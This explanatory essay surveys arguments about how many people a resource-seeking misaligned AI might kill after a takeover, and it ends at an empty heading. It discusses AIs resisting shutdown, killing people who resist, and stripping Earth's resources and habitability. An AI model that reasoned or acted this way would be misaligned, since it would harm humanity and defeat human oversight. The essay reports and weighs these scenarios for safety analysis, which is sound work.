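# How human resistance shapes the harm a resource-seeking misaligned AI would cause

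## Why would an AI that wants resources be a danger to people?

Much research on AI safety concerns a possible future system that outperforms people at planning, science and engineering and pursues its own goals. Researchers call such a system misaligned when its goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Whatever its goals, a misaligned AI will probably have a use for energy, matter and computing power. People depend on the same resources. The grid that powers a data centre also powers hospitals, and farmland is a good place to put solar panels. People may also resist, which here means making any deliberate effort to stop, slow or reverse an AI's gain of power, from switching off machines to using armed force. An AI could therefore cause deaths by using up what people need to live, or by attacking people because they resist. It is not obvious which danger is larger, or whether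 resistance would reduce or increase the number of deaths.

### How very different goals lead to the same behaviour

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In the transcript of a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. More computers would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Space, time, energy and matter also help with almost any goal, and a robot that only wants to play chess doesn't care whom it hurts in getting them.

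The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a more careful argument. He separates final goals, which an agent has for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it has because they help with something else. His starting point is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can count on a very clever AI being a kind one. The next step is that a few instrumental goals help with nearly every final goal. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. An observer who knows nothing about an AI's final goal can therefore still guess at some of what it will do. (Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives", because it suggests an inner urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, and nobody has a drive to do it.)

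Even an AI with a modest goal could have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still some small chance that it has miscounted or that one is defective, so it can use extra resources to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI keeps going if it gives up nothing to get the resources and no other action scores higher. Likewise, an AI that cares only about one small region of space could use the rest of the cosmos for defences and for computers to plan with. Both examples depend on expansion becoming easier. With self-replicating space probes, one successful launch eventually recovers all the resources spent on expansion.

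Bostrom also limits the claim. An agent may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort if it has no easy way to get or use them, or if it faces competitors of similar power. An AI that is just starting to gain power, while human institutions still function around it, seems closer to these exceptions than to the paperclip maker.

Bostrom concludes that even an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. In a footnote, he gives two reasons this could endanger people: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

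### Useful to have, rational to pursue

In a 2014 book, Bostrom went further and suggested, with some hedging, that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an AI would be better off with great resources, it doesn't follow that trying to get them is rational. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure.

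To see how much survives, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. Every way $W$ that the world could turn out gets a number $D(W)$ for how well it satisfies her. Sia rates an act $A$ by its expected utility,

$$EU(A)=\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W),$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of $W$ if she does $A$, and she picks the act with the highest rating. For any two acts in a one-off decision, Gallow proves, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. Faced with "seize the power grid" and "leave it alone", Sia could go either way.

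Some leanings appear once there are more options or a series of choices. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, she tends to keep her desires as they are, and she favours choices that lead to further choices. For example, suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, there is only a one in ten chance that she wants the first one most, so she will usually wait. But keeping choices open is not the same as hoarding resources. Stopping to gather power would only delay an AI that just wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow also notes that a plan to exterminate humanity might depend heavily on how people respond, which would count against it for an agent that prefers to leave little to chance.

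In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) observes that money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone arguing that resource-seeking leads to catastrophe has to show that AIs will want power so much, and care about people so little, that they will accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

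Mathematical results have not closed that gap. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that an agent does best by keeping its options open under most ways of shuffling rewards among the states it can reach. Shutdown leads to no other state, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now enter Dreamland. If that conclusion is absurd, then counting options is a poor guide to what a real AI would do.

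Thorstad's other evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This weakens the case that an AI would be too literal-minded to understand what people mean. But a refusal in conversation is little evidence of what a much more capable agent would do when it had something to gain.

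The reply that engages most directly with Gallow and with Thorstad's earlier work comes from Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, who sets out to save part of the claim. Tarsney models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events. The value of a position $t$ is the value of the best prospect the agent can still reach from it:

$$u(t)=\max_{l\in L(t)}u(l),$$

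where $L(t)$ is the set of those prospects. Suppose the agent can reach from position A everything it could reach from B, and more besides. Then A is at least as good as B whatever the agent's final goal is. The trouble is that real choices rarely line up like this. A fleet of ships opens some futures and a chip factory opens others, and which of them amounts to more power depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that holds across goals can rank all the options an agent might face, which limits how much anyone can predict from it. The prediction gets better, he argues, for agents with a good shot at absolute or near-absolute power. The formula makes the reason fairly plain, since a position from which an agent can bring about anything includes what every other position offers.

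That is a significant defense of the argument, because a successful takeover would give an AI near-absolute power. It doesn't answer Gallow's point about the drawbacks of seeking power, since gaining that much may be dangerous for the AI, partly because people would resist. The objections seriously weaken the claim that a superintelligence with random goals would probably wipe people out, but they have much less bearing on what happens if an AI does go after resources on a large scale. Thorstad's point still applies in that case, since an AI could want a great deal of power and still place some value on human lives.

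### Indifference and hostility

An AI that wants resources could endanger people without disliking them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms "which it can use for something else."

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would not spare them just because the sun holds far more energy than the living things on Earth. It could take both, as long as each yields more energy than collecting it uses. He compares this to what happened to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, though nobody had anything against them. The horses that remain are there largely because some people like having them around.

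Soares gives another reason, unrelated to atoms. A humanity that has just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. An AI that killed people to prevent this would still be indifferent to them in Yudkowsky's sense, because it would be removing a danger. A hostile AI would want people dead, or want something done to them that amounts to death, as an end in itself. Unlike an indifferent AI, it would have a reason to seek out people who were neither in its way nor a threat to it.

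### What counts as takeover, and how to count the dead

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the most explicit definitions. It defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. Disempowerment is broader and means that humans lose control over their future, whether or not they die. A takeover therefore disempowers people by definition, but how many of them it kills is a separate question.

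Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years, caused by the takeover. He also counts it as death if people are changed against their will so drastically that they become, in effect, someone else. He doesn't count "uploading", the copying of a person's mind into a computer, as death if the person is content with that.

Expected fatalities are the average share of living people killed, weighted by the probability of each outcome, or $\sum_i p_i f_i$, where outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and kills a share $f_i$ of people. The word "expected" can mislead because very different forecasts can give the same figure. If one forecaster thinks a takeover is equally likely to kill everyone or nobody, the expected share is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50%. If another is certain that it would kill exactly half, the expected share is 1 × 50% = 50%. Both figures equal four billion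 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. But the first forecaster puts the chance of extinction at one half and rules out the outcome that the second considers certain, while the second puts the chance of extinction at zero. Greenblatt's rough guess of around 50% expected deaths, with extinction about 25% likely, matches neither forecast.

### Three routes to mass death

Greenblatt sorts the ways in which a takeover could kill very large numbers of people by the AI's reason for doing what it does.

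Killing people may help the AI take over or hold on to power afterwards. Greenblatt also counts deaths from failed takeover attempts. If there are many rogue AIs, it is more likely that one of them would gain from something like a pandemic, even if it never ends up in charge. He thinks weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, since they would be less confident of winning otherwise. Killing can also be bad strategy, for instance if the AI needs human allies for a while. His estimate of deaths from this cause therefore ranges from almost no one to a majority of people.

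People may die as a by-product of industrial expansion, in which AIs very rapidly build factories and robots and increase energy use. This could make the planet uninhabitable even if the AIs aren't trying to harm anyone. Greenblatt thinks it would kill everyone by default if the AIs held all power and had no motive at all to keep people alive.

An AI might also actively want to kill people. Much of the data and many of the tasks used to train AIs involve people, so training might give an AI odd preferences about them, some of which could be lethal. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, though not negligible, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the humans now alive.

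Resistance affects these routes in two opposite ways. It can stop the AI. If engineers cut off a misaligned system before it gains much power, nobody dies by any of the three routes. Even resistance that would eventually fail may deter an AI, since it has less reason to start a struggle that it expects to be difficult and uncertain.

But resistance can also give the AI a reason to kill. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) lists ways to get resources that someone else holds, from trade to manipulation, theft, domination and murder. How hard the owners fight presumably affects which of these the AI picks. Omohundro also wrote on his site, Self-Aware Systems, that if people keep trying to stop the chess robot, it will develop a subgoal of stopping them permanently.

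The strength of that reason depends on how much of a threat people are. In a comment under Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, while a very powerful one could protect itself from people with very little effort. On that view, the most dangerous opponent is an AI strong enough to fight but still short of a decisive advantage, a lead in power so large that no opponent can stop its holder. Staying peaceful would not entirely remove the motive, because Soares's worry is that people could build a rival superintelligence, and peaceful people would still know how to do that.

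## How would an AI's use of Earth's resources harm people if nobody resisted?

If an AI controlled the world's industry, nobody tried to stop it, and it didn't care whether people lived or died, what killed them would depend mostly on how big that industry had become. Competition for land, water and power needs no new technology and could start almost at once. Waste heat would become dangerous once energy use had grown a few hundredfold. Blocking out the Sun or taking the planet apart would need machines that nobody yet knows how to build.

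### How fast a robot economy could grow

Building more factories has limited use today because there are only so many people to work in them. If AIs and robots did all the work, industry could produce its own workforce, and growth would depend on how quickly machines could make more machines.

Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that speed from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. His more technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the method. Write $x$ for the list of what each of 398 industries produces in a year. Part of that output, $Ax$, goes into making other products, as steel goes into cars. Another part, $Dx$, replaces equipment that wears out. The rest can become new equipment. If the economy needs a stock of equipment $Bx$ to produce $x$, then to grow at rate $g$ it has to add $gBx$ every year,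 so

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx.$$

Only one growth rate $g$ solves this with every industry producing something, and it is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. The doubling time is $\ln 2/g$, or about $0.69/g$.

Binder calculates that the economy would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year if factories ran around the clock, as they might in wartime, and robots cost $30,000 each. Poorer ores, the move away from fossil fuels and construction time lower this to 0.59, which means the economy doubles every 1.2 years. If every machine ran 168 hours a week, it would double in about nine months. These figures are for an economy in which people consume nothing. If people keep a moderate share of the output, Binder finds that the economy doubles every 1.2 to 2.2 years.

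Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimate that robot factories using current technology would double about once a year. Before that, they expect a stage in which AIs direct human workers and raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. To get this figure, they multiply rough guesses of a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run organisations, and a twofold gain from more people doing manual work. A commenter under *The Industrial Explosion* thinks the forecast is too slow, because some living things already copy themselves within days or weeks and a superintelligence could presumably design something faster.

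The start would be slower than these rates suggest, because the world has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder thinks total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He assumes that AI can already do the work. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, to the Effective Altruism Forum remarks that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, although the possibility is what matters here.

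### Competition for land, water and power

A milder form of this competition already exists. AI used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, project that AI would use as much electricity as everyone else combined by around 2050 if its use kept growing at the recent rate of about 15% a year. A robot economy would get there sooner. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers during the build-up, raising the prices of physical goods at first. An AI that controlled industry could get these resources without outbidding anyone.

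Land would probably not be the first problem. If solar panels turn a fifth of the light that reaches them into electricity, panels for four times today's energy use would cover around 1% of all land, plus some extra to allow for clouds and the gaps between panels. After six doublings of today's energy use, they would need at least an eighth of all land, and after nine, more land than exists. Farming occupies about a third of all land now, so a solar-powered expansion would start to crowd out food production between the sixth and ninth doublings.

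People could go hungry much earlier than that. Modern farms depend on fuel, fertiliser, spare parts and trucks. Fertiliser plants and power stations both run on natural gas, and mines and cooling systems draw on the same rivers as irrigation. An AI that diverted these supplies to its factories could cause a famine even if it left farmland alone.

However, an AI at this stage may still need people. In Davidson and Hadshar's account, early growth comes from human labour, and Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Starving them would slow that growth. Competition is probably most dangerous to people after robots have replaced most workers but while the AI still gets nearly all its resources from Earth.

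### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The planet can only get rid of it by radiating more into space, and to do that it has to get warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for this, which comes to

$$\Delta T=T_0\left[\left(1+\frac{P}{P_{\text{sun}}}\right)^{1/4}-1\right].$$

Here $T_0$ is the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15 °C, $P$ is the power that people or machines use, and $P_{\text{sun}}$ is the sunlight that Earth absorbs. People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20.5 terawatts. Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre, which averages out to 340 watts per square metre over the whole globe, day and night. Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the rest, about 121,000 terawatts in total.

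| Doublings from today | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,300 | 1.1% | 0.8 °C |
| 9 | 10,500 | 8.7% | 6 °C |
| 10 | 21,000 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 12 | 84,000 | 69% | 41 °C |

(Some calculations start from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space. That lowers the warming figures by about a tenth.)

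The heat would do little harm for most of this growth, but enormous harm towards the end. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Around 12 °C could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals, and around 42 °C Earth could start to lose its water. Going from 6 °C to 42 °C would take only about three doublings, or three years at one doubling a year.

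The actual warming would probably be worse, because the formula leaves out atmospheric changes caused by the heat. After six doublings, waste heat would add about 2.6 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. Greenhouse gases people have already released add about 2.7 watts per square metre, and Earth has warmed by more than 0.8 °C since industry began.

If total energy use followed the path that Binder gives for electricity, the first two doublings would take six years. The ninth doubling would then come in year 13 if energy use doubled every year after that, or in year 20 if it doubled every two years. Reaching it by either date would require no new physics or space launches, but growth would have to continue at a rate that no large economy has ever managed.

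Other forecasts are much longer. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. They take that growth rate from AI's use of electricity. But reaching 100 °C would require a roughly 22,000-fold increase in total energy use, and the same increase in AI's power use alone would warm the planet by less than 1 °C. So the 67-year figure seems to assume that all energy use grows as fast as AI's. DSHR's Blog also notes in *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) that people would be in serious trouble long before the surface boiled.

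Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear power does for the same output. Nuclear power releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, while solar panels use light that would mostly have warmed the planet anyway. Panels add heat mainly because they are darker than the surface they cover. Balbi and Lingam estimate that this extra heat is at most about 30% of the power generated by ideal panels. Real panels have a smaller advantage over nuclear power because they waste much of the light they absorb. A solar-powered AI would therefore probably run out of land at about the point where a nuclear-powered one made the planet too hot.

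Burning fossil fuels would harm people earlier. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that quadrupling the size of the economy would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but Binder expects its effect on the climate to limit its use. An AI that didn't care about the climate might ignore that limit. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano considers it both more plausible and much more important that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate than that an AI would do something to the Sun.

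### The Sun and the living world

Nate Soares's argument in that post relies more on the Sun. An AI might surround it with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that catches most of its light. Earth would then freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

The gap would be very small. Earth has a radius $R$ of about 6,400 kilometres and lies at a distance $d$ of about 150 million kilometres, so the share of sunlight it catches is

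$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}\approx 4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. For someone with 170 billion dollars, the same share would be about 77 dollars.

A Dyson sphere, which would collect all of the Sun's light, is also a long way off. Reaching that much power would take about 44 doublings of today's energy use, compared with nine or ten to produce deadly amounts of waste heat. Even if energy use doubled every year, this would take more than four decades, and it would require far more mining and manufacturing in space than exists today. An AI that kept its industry on Earth would make the planet uninhabitable well before it could cover the Sun. Losing sunlight is mainly a danger if the AI moves most of its industry into space early, which it might do because Earth is a bad place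 to get rid of heat.

The biosphere is a more accessible source of energy, since burning it would take little more than harvesters and furnaces. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of it gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. If that holds for the land, burning everything that grows there would supply today's world with energy for several decades, but it would also destroy the food supply.

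But the AI could burn this fuel only once. By the time its industry had doubled nine times, the fuel would run it for about a month, and the Sun gives off the same amount of energy in less than a thousandth of a second. Christiano calls the benefit a rounding error next to what it would take to keep Earth livable. An AI that burned the forests for fuel would most likely do it early, when it was short of energy and in a hurry.

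Taking living things apart for their atoms, or taking apart the planet itself, would require something like the very small machines that Davidson and Hadshar place in the last stage of their forecast. One commenter under Soares's post doubts that nanotechnology efficient enough to do this will ever be possible. Even if that is right, people could still die from heat or hunger.

### What it would cost to leave people alive

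Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, so sparing people would mean giving up that much. Ryan Greenblatt argues in his notes for Redwood Research that most of this loss would probably come from delay, since an AI that had to keep people alive couldn't expand quite as fast. Hardly any of it would come from the sunlight or metal that people would use.

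An AI that wants as much matter and energy as possible would lose some of it by delaying the launch of its probes, because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are moving away, and beyond a certain distance even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light would never catch up with them. Every year, more galaxies pass permanently out of reach.

An AI that waits a year to expand should lose only roughly one part in ten billion of what it could ever reach, because the universe expands noticeably only over billions of years. Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the loss would be well under a billionth. Christiano also thinks a month is more likely than a year. He says the delay should be only hours or days on the view of people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI to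 advance much more suddenly.

Is a month realistic? Suppose an AI's industry would grow at rate $g$ if it reinvested everything, and that it instead gives people a fixed amount each year, equal to a share $s$ of its net output at the start. If the industry begins at size $K_0$, its size after $t$ years is

$$K(t)=K_0\left[s+(1-s)e^{gt}\right].$$

The growing term soon swamps the other one. From then on, the industry is always behind where it would have been by

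$$\text{delay}=\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

At Binder's growth rate of 0.59, giving people about 5% of the initial output would cause a one-month delay. Giving them half would cause a 14-month delay. People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and letting them continue would cause a delay of at least 2.7 years. Greenblatt's estimate therefore holds only if people survive on a small part of what they now have, or if industry grows much faster than Binder calculates. Both are possible. Bare survival takes far fewer resources than present living standards, and if industry doubled every month, giving people even half of the initial output would cause a delay of only a month.

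Sparing people would use up very little of what an AI might ever reach. Even if it delayed the AI by three years, the AI would lose less than a billionth of those resources. But people would take a much larger share of what Earth offers in the first years. They now use essentially all the energy the world produces. If they kept their 20 terawatts, they would still be using half of the total after production doubled once, and about 1.6% after it doubled six times. If all eight billion lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, they would occupy about 4% of the land. An AI could easily spare that much later on, but people would need food before then.

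Early delays matter most to an AI with rivals. At Binder's growth rate, an AI that loses a month ends up about 5% smaller than it would have been, and one that loses a year ends up about 45% smaller. If several AIs are fighting over resources, that could decide the outcome, even though the galaxies lost to the delay would be negligible. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could get a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believes. Greenblatt adds that delay could also matter a lot to an impatient AI, such as one that sees a month's wait as losing more than a millionth of the value at stake.

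### Earth, shelters or scanned minds

The length of the delay depends on what the AI tries to save. Preserving Earth would require the AI to give up the most resources, because it limits how much heat and pollution industry can produce there. Greenblatt still estimates that the AI would lose less than a billionth of its resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boil would take less. Uploading people's minds would take the least, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources or less.

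Keeping people alive takes more energy than their bodies use. Yudkowsky points out that a body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 4% of the energy that people use now. That figure covers only the energy in food once someone has eaten it. It leaves out growing the food and keeping the air breathable, which now rely largely on natural processes. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay notes that once an AI has begun to dismantle Earth, air, food and a safe place to live become complicated products that take many resources to provide. An AI that cared about people only a little would then have to give up more than a small amount of resources to shelter them.

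The ranking also changes with time. Nobody can yet upload a human mind. If the planet became too hot before an AI could do that, the option that needs the fewest resources wouldn't be available in time. Building shelters for eight billion people would be a huge project, competing with the factories for builders and materials. In the early years, it might be easier for an AI to slow its expansion on Earth than to move everyone indoors.

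Sheltering ten thousand people would take far fewer resources than sheltering everybody and could be enough to prevent human extinction, but it would save only about one person in 800,000. The tiny amount of resources needed to avoid extinction is therefore a poor guide to the amount needed to avoid mass death, which depends much more on what the AI does while it is still short of resources.

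## Would an AI pay a small cost to leave people alive?

An AI that placed even a little value on human life might give up a billionth of its resources to preserve it, because the loss would be so small, but an AI that placed no value on it wouldn't. If nobody resisted, the number of deaths would therefore depend largely on whether a misaligned AI cared slightly about people and whether that would change what it did.

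### Why a slight concern could be enough

Paul Christiano made the case for survival in a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. He argues that most societies would spend far more than that on many minor aims, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A billionth is about $100,000 a year, roughly enough to employ one or two park rangers.

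Christiano also thinks that preferences form in messy ways, so an AI could, for many different reasons, end up caring a little about the civilisation that built it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let anyone be confident it wouldn't. He could accept putting the chance that it would care at 50%, but not at 10%.

If an AI gains so little by killing people, a slight wish for them to be dead could also decide the matter. Christiano accepts this. He thinks an AI might kill everyone out of pure indifference, but considers that less likely than deaths from fighting between AIs, from a weak AI's takeover, or from an AI with another preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

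In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AIs that had taken over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else offered them something in return. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80 = 68%) that the AIs have a small motive and it is enough. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs would have a much stronger motive, enough to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles. Including this possibility raises the estimate only to about 72%.

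### Peaches, apples and galaxies

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares a superintelligence to the billionaire Bernard Arnault to argue that wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if he gave $77 each to random goals until his money ran out, he could fund only about two billion of them, and there are far more possible goals than that.

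Commenters objected that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one estimate. But he gives it to causes he has chosen, so a stranger can't count on getting any. A better objection is that humanity differs from a random stranger asking for money because people already exist, so an AI in control of Earth has to do something about them, even if it never considers most other possible causes. Yudkowsky's argument is also a reply to people who think an AI would spare Earth just because the solar system is large, so it doesn't address Christiano's claim that the AI would want to spare it.

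An objection in the comments on Greenblatt's notes applies to Christiano's argument. The commenter imagines valuing peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Someone with those tastes would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit money on apples, because every purchase goes to whatever they value most. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with people in it to an otherwise identical one without them, but still never spare anyone, because it would always have a better use for the matter and energy.

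Even a tiny share of an AI's resources could be enormous. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy. Another commenter estimates that a person might need about eight tonnes of matter to live in minimal comfort, and that an advanced computer of the same mass could do about $10^{39}$ operations a second. All of today's computers together would need around three billion years to match one second of that computer's work. An AI that wanted computation would therefore give up a great deal for each person, even though it would still have nearly everything.

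Greenblatt replies that the person buying fruit has only a slight preference for apples over nothing. By slight caring, he means being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, even after finding out that one is extremely rich. A little algebra shows the difference. Let $R$ be everything the AI could ever reach, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share it would lose by sparing people. If it values human survival as much as some fixed amount of resources $h$, it spares people only if

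$$h>\varepsilon R.$$

The richer the AI expects to be, the harder this condition is to meet. With a billion galaxies within reach and a loss of one billionth, people would have to be worth more than a galaxy to it. But if it values human survival as much as a fixed share $w$ of whatever it has, the condition is

$$wR>\varepsilon R,\quad\text{or}\quad w>\varepsilon.$$

The number of galaxies no longer matters because the total cancels out. An AI willing to give up one millionth of its resources to leave people alive would then be willing to give up a thousand times what is needed.

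The kind of concern an AI has depends on how it values additional resources. The fruit argument assumes that the AI values the billionth galaxy as much as the first and judges a plan only by how matter ends up arranged. Greenblatt agrees that such an AI wouldn't care about keeping people alive, since to the AI they just happened to be using the atoms first.

An AI could behave differently if each additional galaxy was worth less to it than the last. For example, if its satisfaction grew with the logarithm of its resources, giving up a share $\varepsilon$ of them would reduce its satisfaction by about $\varepsilon$, however much it had. Greenblatt says he isn't relying on such diminishing returns. He thinks an AI might also care about what it does to those who already exist. He suggests that even people who mostly judge actions by the total good they produce probably wouldn't kill everyone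 on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

His critics answer that this is a fact about people. One commenter doubts that it would carry over to AIs that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Another compares it to scope insensitivity, the human habit of barely reacting to the size of the stakes, and argues that a mind with that habit would be much worse at many other things. The second argument seems weak, because an AI could count galaxies accurately and still refuse to kill anyone for one. The first is harder to answer. People are the only minds of this kind anyone has been able to study, and their concern for others developed under particular conditions. As the essay *niceness is unnatural* points out, people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so pretenders do worse. Developers also reward AIs for seeming considerate, but nobody knows whether that produces real concern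 or only the appearance of it.

In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough about keeping people alive for its own sake at about 35%, though elsewhere in the same discussion he said roughly 50%.

### Caring about people in the wrong way

In his reply to Christiano under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans, and he counts that as killing the originals.

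Yudkowsky and Soares develop this worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who loves nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children. Similarly, an AI that liked having people around would probably also want to change them, because its other preferences would affect how it acted on that one. Even an AI that wanted free people to get what they want could go badly wrong. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. They offer these as examples of the many ways to care a little, not as predictions.

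Most of their argument is about whether people would have a good future, which is much harder to get than survival. It would be terrible for an AI to keep people in a small artificial world and hold them to the values of the 2020s forever, but it wouldn't be killing them. Greenblatt counts drastically changing people against their will as death, so the disagreement is partly about what would happen and partly about what counts as death.

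The supplement raises a problem for survival too. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes observes that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as well as people would have to give up far more to act on its concern. It could move people into shelters, but it couldn't easily do the same with whole ecosystems. If its concern were just large enough to protect people, spreading it over every animal could leave too little to protect anyone.

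### Payment from elsewhere

Even an AI that didn't care about people might keep them alive if somebody else offered it something in return. Aliens that it met later might want to buy them, or copies of their minds. In a stranger version, called acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would want and would do in return, then act as if they had made a deal. Greenblatt puts the chance that some kind of trade would give AIs enough reason to keep people alive at about 75%, provided the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else. He guesses that trade makes up around 60% of his case for a small motive, and the AI's own concern around 40%. One critic in the comments thinks even 10% is too high for people getting to live on, because the buyers could want many different things, such as people frozen at their present stage of development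 or kept in a zoo. Greenblatt would find it surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider about as bad as death. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's minds and sell them to aliens. But in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, written as So8res, he rejects the idea that an AI would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. There is no evidence that any such buyers exist, so 75% seems far too confident. Greenblatt accepts that his estimates for trade and for the AI's own concern are linked, since anyone who came to doubt that AIs would be kind should have similar doubts about the buyers.

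### Impatience and mistakes

An AI that cares slightly about people, in the way Greenblatt means, could still let them die if it was impatient. An AI that valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4% of the total value by waiting a month. To accept that loss, it would have to value people's survival at more than one part in 250 of the total, millions of times more than a patient AI would need to.

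Greenblatt takes some comfort in impatient AIs having less reason to take over, since much of the value may be gone by the time they succeed. They would also be more willing to accept deals from people. This holds for very impatient AIs but doesn't help much with mildly impatient ones. For an AI that discounts the future at 5% a year, a takeover that took five years would still be worth about 78% as much as an immediate one. Such an AI would have nearly as much reason to take over as a patient one, but it would have to care far more about people to spare them afterwards.

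An AI might also fail to act on its concern for people. Organisations are bad at looking after tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even those that need very little money, because someone still has to pay attention to them. Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that AIs would have the same problem. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better than a human organisation at handling small side projects.

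A commenter suggests that an AI might fail to save Earth if it chooses partly at random, favouring whatever it values most. It might sometimes save Earth if that took a single choice, but a long plan would give it a new chance to change its mind at every step. If it had a 90% chance of sticking with the plan at each of 50 steps, it would finish only about 0.5% of the time. A very capable AI would presumably be better at keeping to its plans. But keeping eight billion people alive while the planet heats up would take a long plan, and a temporary lapse in the supply of food or air could kill most of them.

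### Why a few days could matter so much

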